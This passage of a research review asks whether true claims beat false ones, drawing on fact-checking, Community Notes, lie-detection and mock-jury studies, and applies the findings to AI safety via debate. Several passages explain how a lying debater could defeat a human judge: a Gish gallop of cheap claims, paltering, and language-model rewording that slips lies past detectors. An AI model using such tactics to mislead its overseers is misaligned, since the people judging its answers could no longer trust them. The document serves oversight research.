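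The 2020 US election experiments gave a similar result. Coppock and colleagues used 21 widely shared falsehoods in close to their original form, along with PolitiFact's published fact-checks. On a 100-point scale, the misinformation raised belief by 4.3 points and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5.

This is the reverse of the laboratory pattern, in which false claims moved people roughly twice as far as corrections did. The most likely reason is that participants were already familiar with the false claims, so seeing them again added little, while the fact-check gave them new information. Unlike the invented warehouse fire, the election falsehoods had been online for an average of 13 days, and many participants had probably seen them or formed a view of the subject. These experiments therefore measure the effect of one more exposure to a false claim, which may be much smaller than the claim's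 total effect. Their ratios are no better a measure of truth advantage than the laboratory ratios, which show the opposite pattern.

A fact-check also has room for an explanation. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested brief replies by ordinary users. The researchers showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false, and put a short correcting comment under four of the false ones. The comments lowered belief by between 0.01 and 0.16 points on a four-point scale. Only one of the six reductions was statistically significant, the one for Indian participants who saw comments with a link to a fact-check. British participants hardly believed the false posts to begin with, which left little to correct, but the effects were small in the other countries too.

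### Knowledge without a change of vote

During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Barrera and colleagues (2020) showed voters misleading claims that Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, had made about immigration. The claims increased support for her. Fact-checks improved the voters' knowledge but did not reduce that support. The researchers suggested that the fact-checks kept voters' attention on immigration, an issue that favoured her.

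*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports a superficially similar result in the United States. Correcting a false claim by Donald Trump made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without changing their opinion of him. But in the 2020 election experiments, the misinformation had barely changed attitudes either, so there was almost no change for the fact-checks to reverse. The French experiment is more troubling because the false claims did win support and the corrections didn't reverse that gain.

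The design of an experiment can also hide a loss of support. *Does truth matter to voters* points out that an earlier study of Trump's statements paired corrections of false statements with an equal number of confirmations of true ones, and the confirmations may have offset the damage to his support. A British study, *Would I lie to you?*, found that people became less willing to vote for politicians after reading fact-checks of their statements, but only for politicians of the party they supported. The proportion of false statements made no significant difference in that study, which counts against the idea that confirmations offset the damage from corrections.

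A debate judge choosing between two policies could likewise accept every correction and still side with the liar, because the liar chose the issue being debated.

### Notes written by the crowd

On X, users can propose a short note correcting a post, and other users rate the note. It appears under the post only if enough people with differing views find it helpful. The notes that appear are usually accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

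*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. A note appeared on 6,757 of them (16.9%). For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control" by combining several posts without a displayed note so that their combined sharing matched the post's until its note appeared. They then compared the two over the next 48 hours. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

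| | Reduction after the note | Reduction over the post's life | Share of activity that came before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 75% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 70% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 68% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 59% |

Notes nearly halved further reposting, but three quarters of the reposts had already happened by the time a note appeared, so notes reduced total reposts of those posts by 11.6%. Posts with notes made up 16.9% of the sample. If they were otherwise typical, notes prevented only about 2% of reposts across the whole sample.

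Nobody assigned these notes at random, so the estimates depend on how good the comparison is. Matching posts on their earlier history rules out the possibility that noted posts were already fading faster. It cannot rule out a difference that emerged just as the note appeared, for instance if raters agreed because a news report had settled the matter. When Slaughter and colleagues pretended each note had appeared an hour early, they found no effect in that hour. Difference-in-differences, an older method, relies on the stronger assumption that noted and unnoted posts would have followed parallel trends without the notes.

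X has also run a randomised test, in which notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misinformation. Random assignment makes that comparison cleaner, but the test misses people who never see a post because someone else did not share it. The result fits fairly well with Slaughter and colleagues' figures, which imply about 38% fewer reposts per view after a note. None of these designs shows what readers believed, since someone may decline to share a post out of embarrassment.

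*Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that no note appeared on 91% of the posts for which someone had proposed one, compared with 83% in Slaughter and colleagues' sample. Both figures leave out false posts that nobody tried to correct, so the share of all false posts without a note must be higher. Raters have to agree across political lines before a note appears. This requirement protects the quality of the notes, but according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), it also makes accurate notes less likely to appear the more polarising the subject is.

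Notes that do appear are late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note, and a mean of 65.7 hours. Objections arrive much sooner. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports that 99.3% of posts that later got a note had a correcting reply within two hours. But so did 79% of a sample of posts that never got a note, so readers can infer little from such a reply about whether a post is false. In the first hours, they lack a trustworthy way to tell good objections from bad ones.

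Users do not seem to become more careful after one of their posts is corrected. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares users whose posts got a visible note with users whose posts had notes proposed but never shown, and finds no detectable difference in how much misleading content they posted afterwards. Users also do not lose many followers over a note.

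### What AI changes

AI makes both misleading posts and corrections easier to write. In *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) expect it to increase the volume and speed of misleading posts, though this is a forecast, not a measured effect. X has let outside AI systems write Community Notes since July 2025.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours from a misleading health post to its first note, and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. An AI system that wrote every note instantly would not remove the wait for ratings. It might lengthen that wait by giving raters more notes to read, and 87.9% of the health notes already fail to get enough ratings. *Better with Experience* (2026), which describes AI agents that write health notes, also warns that faster writing does not remove this delay.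 *Beyond the Crowd* proposes using language models to speed up evaluation as well, but readers would then have to trust the model instead of a politically mixed crowd.

Earlier detection may help more. *Specious Sites* describes a system that can point fact-checkers to a false story long before it peaks, so they can start work before most of its audience has seen it.

In a debate between AI systems, both sides can have the same computing power, so the effort of writing a refutation matters less than it does for a journalist. The judge's time is still scarce, so Brandolini's law then applies to how many words the judge has to read.

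### Ten false claims and a word limit

A formal debate removes most of the handicaps that fact-checkers face. There is always a critic, the reply comes in the next turn, and the judge who reads the lie also reads the answer. But a refutation can still be longer than the claim. "The bridge passed every inspection" is five words, and to refute it a critic may have to identify the failed inspection, describe the defect, and explain why a later repair did not fix it.

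Debaters can exploit this by making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named the tactic the "Gish gallop" in 1994, after the creationist Duane Gish.

Suppose two debaters have 300 words each to argue about whether a bridge is safe to reopen. The liar says it is, makes ten false claims of 15 words each, and keeps 150 words for replies. The critic needs 60 words to refute each claim, four times as many as the liar used to make it, which is well below the tenfold ratio in Brandolini's law. The critic still runs out of words after refuting five claims, leaving the other five unanswered.

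If the judge starts at even odds and each unrefuted claim multiplies the odds that the bridge is safe by 1.3, ten unrefuted claims leave the judge 93% confident that it is safe. If the critic refutes five of them, the judge is still 79% confident and rules for the liar, even though the critic refuted every claim it answered. If a refutation took ten times as many words as the claim, the critic could answer only two, and the judge would be 89% confident.

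The critic does better if exposing one falsehood also discredits the claims around it. If one proven falsehood lost the debate, 60 words would be enough. That rule suits an argument in which each step depends on the last, because one false step breaks it. It suits a list of independent reasons less well, because nine can be sound when the tenth is wrong. An honest debater who made one mistake would also lose.

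Without such a rule, the judge has to decide how far to distrust unanswered claims. In Altay and colleagues' experiment, correcting four false posts did not make people doubt the two uncorrected ones. A debate judge has more reason for doubt, because the same debater made all ten claims. But if the judge gives the unanswered claims any weight, a critic who has used every word on refutation loses. The critic would do better to refute three claims and use the other 120 words for direct evidence that the bridge is unsafe. To outweigh the seven unanswered claims, that evidence would have to cut the odds that the bridge is safe by a factor of more than six, which a report of a cracked main girder might do.

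Debate designers can also limit the number of claims, as the OpenAI team did when it allowed two to four per round. With three claims, the critic could refute them all in 180 words. But a liar limited to three will choose the claims that take longest to refute, and the voter-suppression rumours of 2022 suggest that those are often first-person accounts that nobody can quickly check.

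## Whether people can tell who is lying

Since at least 1941, psychologists have tested how well people can tell who is lying, and they find that most people have very little skill at it. A judge who has no time to check every claim would therefore probably gain little by siding with whichever debater seems honest.

### About 54% correct

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people, with no training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, which is now the standard figure. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, since usually half the statements were lies. In a typical study, about 40 people watched or listened to 16 speakers for just under a minute each. The most accurate group in any of the studies averaged 73%.

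Judges recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. This gap reflects truth bias, a tendency to believe people whether or not they are honest. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to reject more truths, so their success with lies came mostly from suspicion rather than skill.

Few of the conditions that Bond and DePaulo compared made much difference. People who saw the speaker without sound did no better than chance, while people who read a transcript did about as well as people who heard a recording. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals did no better than laypeople who judged the same statements. Having seen the speaker before raised accuracy from 52% to 56%, and lies were slightly harder to spot if the liar had time to prepare. The overall accuracy of 54% corresponds to an effect size of about d = 0.4, which sounds more impressive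 only because judges differ so little in accuracy.

In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, the same two researchers found that people vary more in how believable they are when lying than in how well they detect lies. Developers would therefore gain little by searching for judges who are unusually good at spotting lies. Training that rewards debaters for winning would also tend to select the believable ones.

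The 54% figure has held up. Earlier and smaller reviews had put accuracy at about 57%. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites meta-analyses from 2011 and 2014 that also put laypeople at about chance, and newer work in which untrained judges scored 54.7% and experts 59.4% on interview transcripts. Paying people to be right does not seem to help much. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, paid judges of 200 videos about news events were not much better than chance.

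A debate judge has a slightly easier task than someone judging a single speaker, because she compares two speakers and may know that one of them is lying. Bond and DePaulo found that truths seemed more honest than lies by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If impressions of honesty follow a bell curve, an honest speaker will seem more honest than a randomly paired liar about 57% of the time.

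### Weak signs or a habit of belief

One explanation is that lying leaves few visible traces. DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs of deception in 2003 and found that most had no connection with lying and the rest had only a weak one. Judges might also be watching for the wrong signs. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations with four meta-analyses and concluded that the weakness of the signs is the main limit on accuracy. Teaching judges which signs to look for would therefore achieve little.

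People are bad at naming the signs of lying. In *I Told You So!*, a replication published in 2026, participants as a group correctly identified only two of ten verbal features that distinguish lies from truths. But people may respond to a sign without being able to name it, so poor answers on a questionnaire do not contradict Hartwig and Bond.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, offers a different account, called truth-default theory. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he argues that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This usually works well because most statements are honest and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. People may often not consider whether someone is being honest. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, notes that participants in typical experiments rarely judge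 honesty until a researcher asks them to.

Levine explains the extra four percentage points by supposing that a few people are terrible liars and the rest are good ones. For example, if one liar in eight were so transparent that everybody noticed, and judges had no skill with anyone else and believed 61% of the remaining statements at random, they would recognise 61% of the truths. They would catch every transparent liar and 39% of the others, or 47% of all liars. Those are the two figures in the 2006 meta-analysis.

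Street disputes the idea that people believe others by default. He argues that people who can see no useful signs make an informed guess based on the situation, and that honesty is usually the best guess. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* found that truth bias disappeared once judges learned that the speaker had a motive to lie. Both theories can explain this result. Levine would call the motive a trigger for suspicion, and Street would call it information about the situation.

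Debate designers can remove the truth bias by telling the judge to expect a liar, but that does not make liars easier to spot. If Levine is right, training would eliminate the transparent liars, leaving a judge who relied on impressions close to guessing.

Some psychologists are more optimistic about people's ability to detect lies. In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people register lies in unconscious reactions, and that they detect lies better when missing one would be dangerous or when accusing someone carries little social risk. The last condition favours a debate judge, who has no friendship with either debater to protect. The argument about unconscious reactions is less relevant to a judge reading text from an AI system, which has no face or voice to reveal a lie.

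### How the share of lies changes the score

In most of these experiments, half the statements are lies, a far higher share than people meet in ordinary life. Hee Sun Park and Levine showed in 2001 how much this share affects overall accuracy, which is the accuracy on truths multiplied by the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies multiplied by the share of lies.

A judge who believes 80% of statements, whether they are true or false, is right about 80% of truths and 20% of lies. If half the statements are lies, her accuracy is 50% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%). If only 10% are lies, her accuracy rises to 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%), although she still cannot tell a lie from a truth. Nine in ten of the statements she rejects in the second case are true.

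*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, confirmed the pattern in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest statements, whether people talked to the speaker or only watched. Burgoon's *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* objects that the experiments rest on a misunderstanding of interactive deception, and that the model is "a description not an explanation". The second objection is fair, but the model's arithmetic holds whatever the reason people are trusting. It does assume that they are equally trusting whatever the mix of truths and lies, and someone who keeps meeting lies may become more suspicious. Researchers are still studying the question, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*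 (2025) reanalyses the 2006 data with the usual fifty-fifty mix in mind.

If exactly one debater is lying, a judge can't raise her score just by being trusting. But she can if researchers score her on individual statements. Suppose each debater makes ten statements and only one of the 20 is false. A judge who believes all 20 will be right about 95% of them, but she won't be able to tell which debater should win.

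### Listening to what people say

People are better at telling who is lying when they attend to the content of a statement and compare it with what they know. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) separates content from cues, which are countable behaviours such as looking away, and from demeanour, the overall impression someone gives. He advises interviewers to ignore both cues and demeanour. Levine has no visual memory, so he could not give a visually detailed account of something he really saw, and an interviewer who treated detail as a sign of honesty might think he was lying.

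Detail is nevertheless among the better signs of whether someone is lying. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, report that truth tellers typically give more details than liars (d = 0.55). This difference exists because people find it hard to invent details. A language model can add any number of them, so the judge in an AI debate would have to ask whether the details are true.

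Blair, Levine and Shaw reported in 2010 that people were better at telling whether someone was lying when they knew the background to the statement. In Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015), Levine says useful context can raise accuracy to as much as 75%. He also cites a 2001 study in which students were close to chance on most interviews but reached 69% when the interviews were about their own campuses. They presumably knew enough about campus life to notice when a story didn't fit.

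Interviewers can also hold back evidence until the suspect has committed to an account. Suppose the police have a parking ticket that places a man's car outside a burgled shop. If they show him the ticket first, he can invent an innocent reason for parking there. If they first ask where he was that evening, an honest man will probably mention the shop, while a guilty one may say he stayed at home. Loconte and colleagues put accuracy at around 70% for a group of methods that includes this one, other interviewing strategies and structured ways of analysing a statement. They add that people often consider this too low for sensitive decisions. It is also well below the 90% that the OpenAI team wanted from debate.

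Levine reports that observers also judge more accurately when the questions are diagnostic, meaning that honest people and liars tend to answer them differently. "Did you enjoy the conference?" is not diagnostic because anyone can say yes, but asking which session overran may catch someone who wasn't there. By contrast, Levine reports that questioning someone without such a plan only makes observers more inclined to believe them. A debate judge could likewise trust a debater merely because they faced hostile questions.

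One main reason to doubt the higher figures is that the lies were often staged. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes a library of almost 300 recordings that Levine's laboratory made for research of this kind. Researchers who stage a lie know which facts matter and can give them to the judges or build questions around them. An investigator with a real case may not know which facts are important.

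The second is that many studies use few liars, however many judges they recruit. If one liar in eight is transparent, as in the earlier example, a study with eight liars has a 34% chance of including no transparent ones, and judges would then catch 39% of the lies. It has a 26% chance of including two or more, and with two the judges would catch 54%. Recruiting more judges would not reduce this variation, because they would all be watching the same eight people. Accuracy of 70% or 75% in a handful of such studies is encouraging, but it could be quite different with new liars and new subjects.

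### Lie-detecting software

Software does better than unaided people. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) pooled 3,653 machine-learning models that classify statements as true or deceptive from their wording, and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Accuracy in the field seems to be stuck between 70% and 75%. The data also have weaknesses. Only about 12% of the research reports clearly specified how researchers knew which statements were true, and 42% dealt with fake reviews. Accuracy also varies with the material. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites work in which AI systems did slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and on opinions about friends, but reached nearly 80% on statements from real trials.

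People tend to waste this advantage. In an experiment by Loconte and colleagues, 373 people read short accounts of operations, car accidents and missed work deadlines, and rated how truthful each one was. Beside each account they saw a rating that they believed came from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up these ratings so that they were right either 89% or 54% of the time.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen false one. This closely resembles the choice a debate judge has to make. The better detector scored 0.90 by itself, and people who saw its ratings scored 0.76. The poor detector scored 0.54, and people who saw its ratings scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

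When the detector rated an account as deceptive, people moved the rating an average of 19 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it rated an account as truthful, they moved the rating only 5 points the other way. They also departed further from the detector when its rating was more confident. Part of that is probably an artefact, because someone who always answers near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme rating than from a moderate one. But this can't explain why people changed "deceptive" ratings more than "truthful" ones. Truth bias and reluctance to call someone a liar are likelier reasons. People who thought they were better than the detector also overruled it more.

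Earlier experiments had similar results. Loconte and colleagues describe one from 2021 in which software was right 69% of the time, but when people were allowed to adjust or overrule it, accuracy fell to chance. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes another, in which an algorithm was right 67% of the time. Only a minority of participants chose to consult it, but those who did almost always followed its advice. The same paper reports that warnings from software worked better when people saw them before watching a video.

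On these numbers, people would usually do best to follow a good detector without question. That would defeat the purpose of having a human judge, and a debater could learn to beat the detector. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, found that lie-detecting software usually classified lies as truths after a language model reworded them. The experiment tested software, and human readers might be harder to fool, but people's 54% accuracy with lies told by other people gives little reason to expect it.

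### How people find out about lies

In everyday life, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. Sánchez and Masip (2020) asked people how they had discovered lies in the past. They had typically found out long after the lie, from another person, physical evidence, a confession, or a conflict with something they already knew. A truthful critic can supply most of this information within minutes by producing a document or pointing out the conflicting fact.

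A contradiction that honest speakers rarely produce is much stronger evidence of lying than a judge's impression. When the judges in the 2006 meta-analysis called a statement a lie, they were right 56% of the time. Suppose a critic can show that 60% of liars have contradicted a record that the judge can read, and that only 5% of honest speakers have done so, through slips of memory. If the speaker was equally likely to be lying or honest beforehand, a judge who sees such a contradiction should be 92% confident that the speaker is lying. If 30% of honest speakers also contradict the record, her confidence should be only 67%. A critic who finds only a clumsy phrase or a wrong date may therefore not have strong evidence of lying.

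The record matters because a fluent liar can keep a story internally consistent. In 2018 Blair, Reimer and Levine argued that a story's agreement with known facts is a better guide to honesty than its internal consistency. Paltering, which means misleading with only true statements, is harder to detect by checking facts because the judge can check each statement and find nothing wrong. The critic then has to show what the opponent left out.

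Lie-detection experiments rarely include a critic. The judge usually sees one speaker at a time, and even when an interviewer confronts the speaker with evidence, nobody argues for a rival answer. Most of these experiments are therefore closer to consultancy, in which a single advocate tries to convince the judge, than to debate.

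## Contests between human advocates

A few experiments come closer to debate than the research on corrections and lie detection does, because they give the judge two advocates who know the truth and want opposite verdicts. Mock trials, public discussions of science, and political campaigns also set advocates against each other, although the two sides may honestly disagree about what is true.

### An honest advocate against one paid to mislead

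Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, recruited 324 students to work on two-option maths problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Students had 60 seconds per problem. They won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank. Some worked alone. Others first heard from two fellow students, whom the experimenters had chosen at random and shown the correct answer. One advocate gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other advocate's gains and losses were reversed. Listeners knew that one advocate wanted them to fail, but not which one, and both advocates were free to lie.

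In the basic version, each advocate could only name an answer. Other versions added fines for lying, a chance that the experimenters would check both statements and replace any false one with the truth, or an exchange of reasons. The table shows, in percentage points, how the advocates' honesty differed from their honesty in the basic version, and how the listeners' accuracy differed from that of students who worked alone.

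| Version | Advocates telling the truth | Listeners answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | +14* |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5* | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, with a $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Exchange of reasons | −11* | +44 |

*Could be due to chance.

In the basic version, listeners benefited mainly when the advocates agreed. The advocates agreed on a false answer only twice, so a listener who trusted any answer they shared was nearly always right. When they disagreed, listeners earned about as much per problem as students who worked alone. The 14-point rise in correct answers makes the benefit look larger, partly because blanks count as wrong answers, so the figure can rise when listeners guess more often. Debate can't depend on agreement, because a dishonest advocate who is trying to win will usually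 disagree.

The fines worked surprisingly well. For each listener a lie moved from the right answer to the wrong one, the liar gained 50 cents instead of losing 50, a difference of $1. With the usual 11 listeners, a lie could be worth up to $11, so only the $15 fine always made honesty more profitable. Yet the $1 fine made advocates about as honest as the $15 fine did. They may have disliked breaking an announced rule, or thought a lie would fool few people. A debater trained to win might not mind breaking the rule.

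The exchange of reasons most resembles debate. Each advocate had three turns to give a reason and respond to the other. They either chose reasons from a prepared list of correct and incorrect ones or wrote their own. Listeners then read a transcript. One advocate always told the truth and the other always lied, so listeners could not benefit from the two agreeing. Listeners were 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students who worked alone. This is good evidence of a truth advantage on these problems, though the liars were students with no practice at the task, and the prepared list gave honest advocates a ready-made explanation.

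In a second analysis of the same experiments, *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) reported that exchanging reasons closed the gap in earnings between students with lower and higher SAT maths scores, but their estimates show that the gap didn't shrink. Among students who worked alone, lower scorers earned 9 cents per problem and higher scorers 16. When advocates exchanged reasons at no charge, the two groups earned 27 and 34 cents, so both gained 18 cents and the gap was still 7. It stopped being statistically significant only because it was estimated less precisely.

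Boudreau and McCubbins compared two advocates with none, so they could not show what the opponent added. An earlier experiment, described in *Jurors are competent cue-takers* (Boudreau 2007), used a single advocate. In one version, the experimenters corrected every false statement and fined the advocate for it. Listeners always heard the truth, but they still answered only 83% of the problems correctly. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari directly compared one advocate with two, in a game where advocates could, at a cost, misreport what they knew. Adding an opponent with the same information and the opposite interest did not improve decisions. An opponent may therefore be of little use to a judge who hears competing claims without the arguments behind them.

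### Expert witnesses

Courts rely on opposing lawyers to expose weak evidence by cross-examining an expert or calling one of their own. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera asks whether these safeguards help jurors who cannot recognise flawed research themselves. For them to work, lawyers have to notice the flaw and jurors have to understand why it matters.

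In one mock-jury experiment on opposing experts, jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some read no reply to the defence expert, some read standard testimony from a prosecution expert, and some read testimony from a prosecution expert who discussed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read either kind of reply convicted more often than those who read none, whether the defence research was sound or flawed. They had become more sceptical of all the expert testimony without getting better at noticing flaws.

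That result counts against the claim on which debate depends. Explaining what was wrong with flawed research damaged it no more than criticism damaged sound research. The scepticism also put the defence at a net disadvantage, because the defence was relying on its expert to create doubt about the defendant's guilt, and an honest expert would have lost as much credibility as a careless one.

Another experiment seems more encouraging. In it, 155 people acted as jurors in a sexual assault trial in which a forensic expert made invalid claims about matching hairs. Testimony from a defence expert led to more acquittals, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But all the jurors heard invalid forensic evidence, so general suspicion could have produced the same verdicts.

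Cross-examination may work better when the flaw is simple. Jacqueline Austin and Kovera reported in 2015 that it could teach mock jurors to notice a missing control group, although earlier experiments had mostly found that cross-examination did little to help jurors judge research. Suppose an expert testifies that 60% of workers exposed to a solvent had headaches. A lawyer can ask how many unexposed workers had headaches. If the expert doesn't know, a juror can see that the 60% proves little, and doesn't have to decide which expert is more trustworthy.

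But cross-examination can make an honest witness look bad. In a formal model by Fluet and Lanzi (2021), the questioner tries to show that the other side is hiding something, and too often succeeds when the other side is hiding nothing. Cross-examination also leads both sides in the model to put less effort into gathering evidence. More information reaches the decision-maker if the witness's own advocate can ask further questions afterwards, which is a reason to let an honest debater answer the last attack.

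### Answering a science denier

The truthful side has a less attentive audience in a public discussion than in a jury trial. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five were about a vaccine against a fictitious disease and one was about climate change. Participants heard or read an interview with someone who rejected the scientific view. In some groups, nobody answered him. In others, an advocate for science replied with facts, exposed the technique behind his argument, or did both.

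For example, the denier says that nobody should have to take a vaccine that is not 100% safe. An advocate using facts describes the vaccine's safety record and the checks on each batch. An advocate exposing the technique calls the denier's demand an "impossible expectation" because no medical treatment, including aspirin, is completely safe.

The table shows how many points people's intention to get vaccinated dropped on a 100-point scale. The figures are averages across the five vaccine experiments, weighted by the number of participants.

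| Reply to the denier | Fall in intention | Share of the loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | – |
| Facts | 4.4 | 69% |
| Exposing the technique | 5.1 | 65% |
| Both | 2.9 | 80% |

When Schmid and Betsch pooled all six experiments, the difference between using one method and using both could have been due to chance, although using both looks best here. Attitudes towards the vaccine were harder to protect. They fell by 14.7 points without a reply, by 6.6 with one method and by 5.0 with both, so the replies prevented 55% to 66% of the loss.

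The denier did less harm when the subject was familiar. In the climate experiment, his message barely changed people's intention to act, even without a reply. Replies did not backfire, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. In the American vaccine experiments, replies prevented about twice as much damage among conservatives as among liberals, because the denier's message did more damage among conservatives when nobody replied. The German experiments showed no such difference, and Schmid and Betsch treat these comparisons as only suggestive.

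A reply that prevents two thirds of the damage does better than most corrections in the psychological literature. But the advocate had the advantage of replying right after the false message, and the denier never got to answer. Schmid and Betsch did not test the reverse case, in which an advocate for science speaks first and a denier replies. A denier could describe a reasonable demand for evidence as an impossible expectation, and the experiments don't show whether an audience would notice that this was false. The results show that the truthful side should answer, but leave open whether a true answer persuades people more than a skilled liar's would.

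### Equal time and competing frames

Even when an advocate for science took part, the discussion usually left people less favourable to the scientific view than before. Schmid and Betsch therefore suggest that a scientist should decline to take part if declining would get the event cancelled. Journalists have a related worry about false balance, in which giving two sides equal time makes a settled question look open.

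In work published in 2016, Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, told people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who did saw less difference between statements on which nearly all the economists agreed and statements on which the panel was split. A comment from a single dissenter made the dissent seem larger, even though participants had the exact numbers in front of them.

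Debate has this problem by design because it always gives the judge one advocate per side. An honest debater can point out that 95% of experts agree, but Koehler's participants already had that kind of information. If a reliable poll of experts exists, a judge may do better to follow it and skip the debate. Many of the questions that people would want AI systems to debate will have no such poll.

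Two advocates can also disagree about which considerations matter without saying anything false. Political scientists call this framing. In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked people about a plan to limit building around a city. One frame stressed that the plan would preserve open space, and the other stressed its economic costs. Each frame shifted opinion when people read it alone. When people read both, the effects largely offset each other, leaving opinion close to that of people who had read neither.

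Chong and Druckman also paired strong frames with weak ones. They had identified the strong ones beforehand by asking other people which arguments were persuasive. The strong frame generally won, even when people saw the weak one more often. So competition protected people against repetition, which would reassure a truthful critic facing a liar who keeps restating a claim.

But a frame's strength here meant its appeal to an audience, and the more appealing frame didn't have to be the more accurate one. These experiments show that hearing both sides doesn't by itself tend to produce the right answer, though they don't show falsehood beating truth, since neither side was lying about the plan. Debate works only if being true makes an argument more persuasive. If the true argument and the false one are equally persuasive, the judge ends up where she started, and if the false one is more persuasive,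 she moves towards it.

In later experiments, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by several weeks, and many people then sided with the one they had read last. A debate puts both arguments in one transcript, which should reduce this effect.

### When one right answer convinces a group

On some problems, being true does make an argument much more persuasive. Psychologists have known for decades that a small group working on a maths problem will usually adopt the right answer if one member has it. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues called this pattern "truth wins". On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, the group tends to adopt the right answer only if at least two members know it, a pattern Laughlin called "truth supported wins".

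Groups can do much better than individuals on reasoning problems. In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of the students who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups.

In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested the possible explanation that the groups were just following their most confident member. They used problems such as this one. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she is unmarried, married Paul is looking at her.

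In the first two experiments, participants answered alone and then read an argument against their answer, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly any who had been right switched to a wrong one. The most confident participants were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. In two more experiments, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, groups discussed the problems. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved similar problems alone, so they had understood the argument rather than just deferring to whoever made it.

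These results are the best evidence for a truth advantage in people. Trouche and colleagues tested arguments for both right and wrong answers, which most experiments on corrections do not, and the arguments for right answers were far more persuasive. The comparison is slightly biased towards truth, because someone who has solved the Linda problem has usually considered and rejected the tempting wrong answer. A liar's argument would tell them nothing new, but a judge who has not solved the problem would lack that protection.

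### Are people gullible?

Mercier has since argued more broadly, in a 2017 review and his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, that people are harder to fool than psychologists used to think. On his account, people compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the arguments, and look for reasons to trust the speaker. If a message fails all three tests, they mostly ignore it. He argues that propaganda and advertising therefore change far fewer minds than their reputation suggests, and that they work best on people who already agree. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaigning in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

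Mercier's argument fits much of the evidence on lies about familiar subjects, such as the finding that repeating well-known political falsehoods has only a small effect. It is also compatible with the warehouse-fire experiments, because the readers had no reason to distrust the report.

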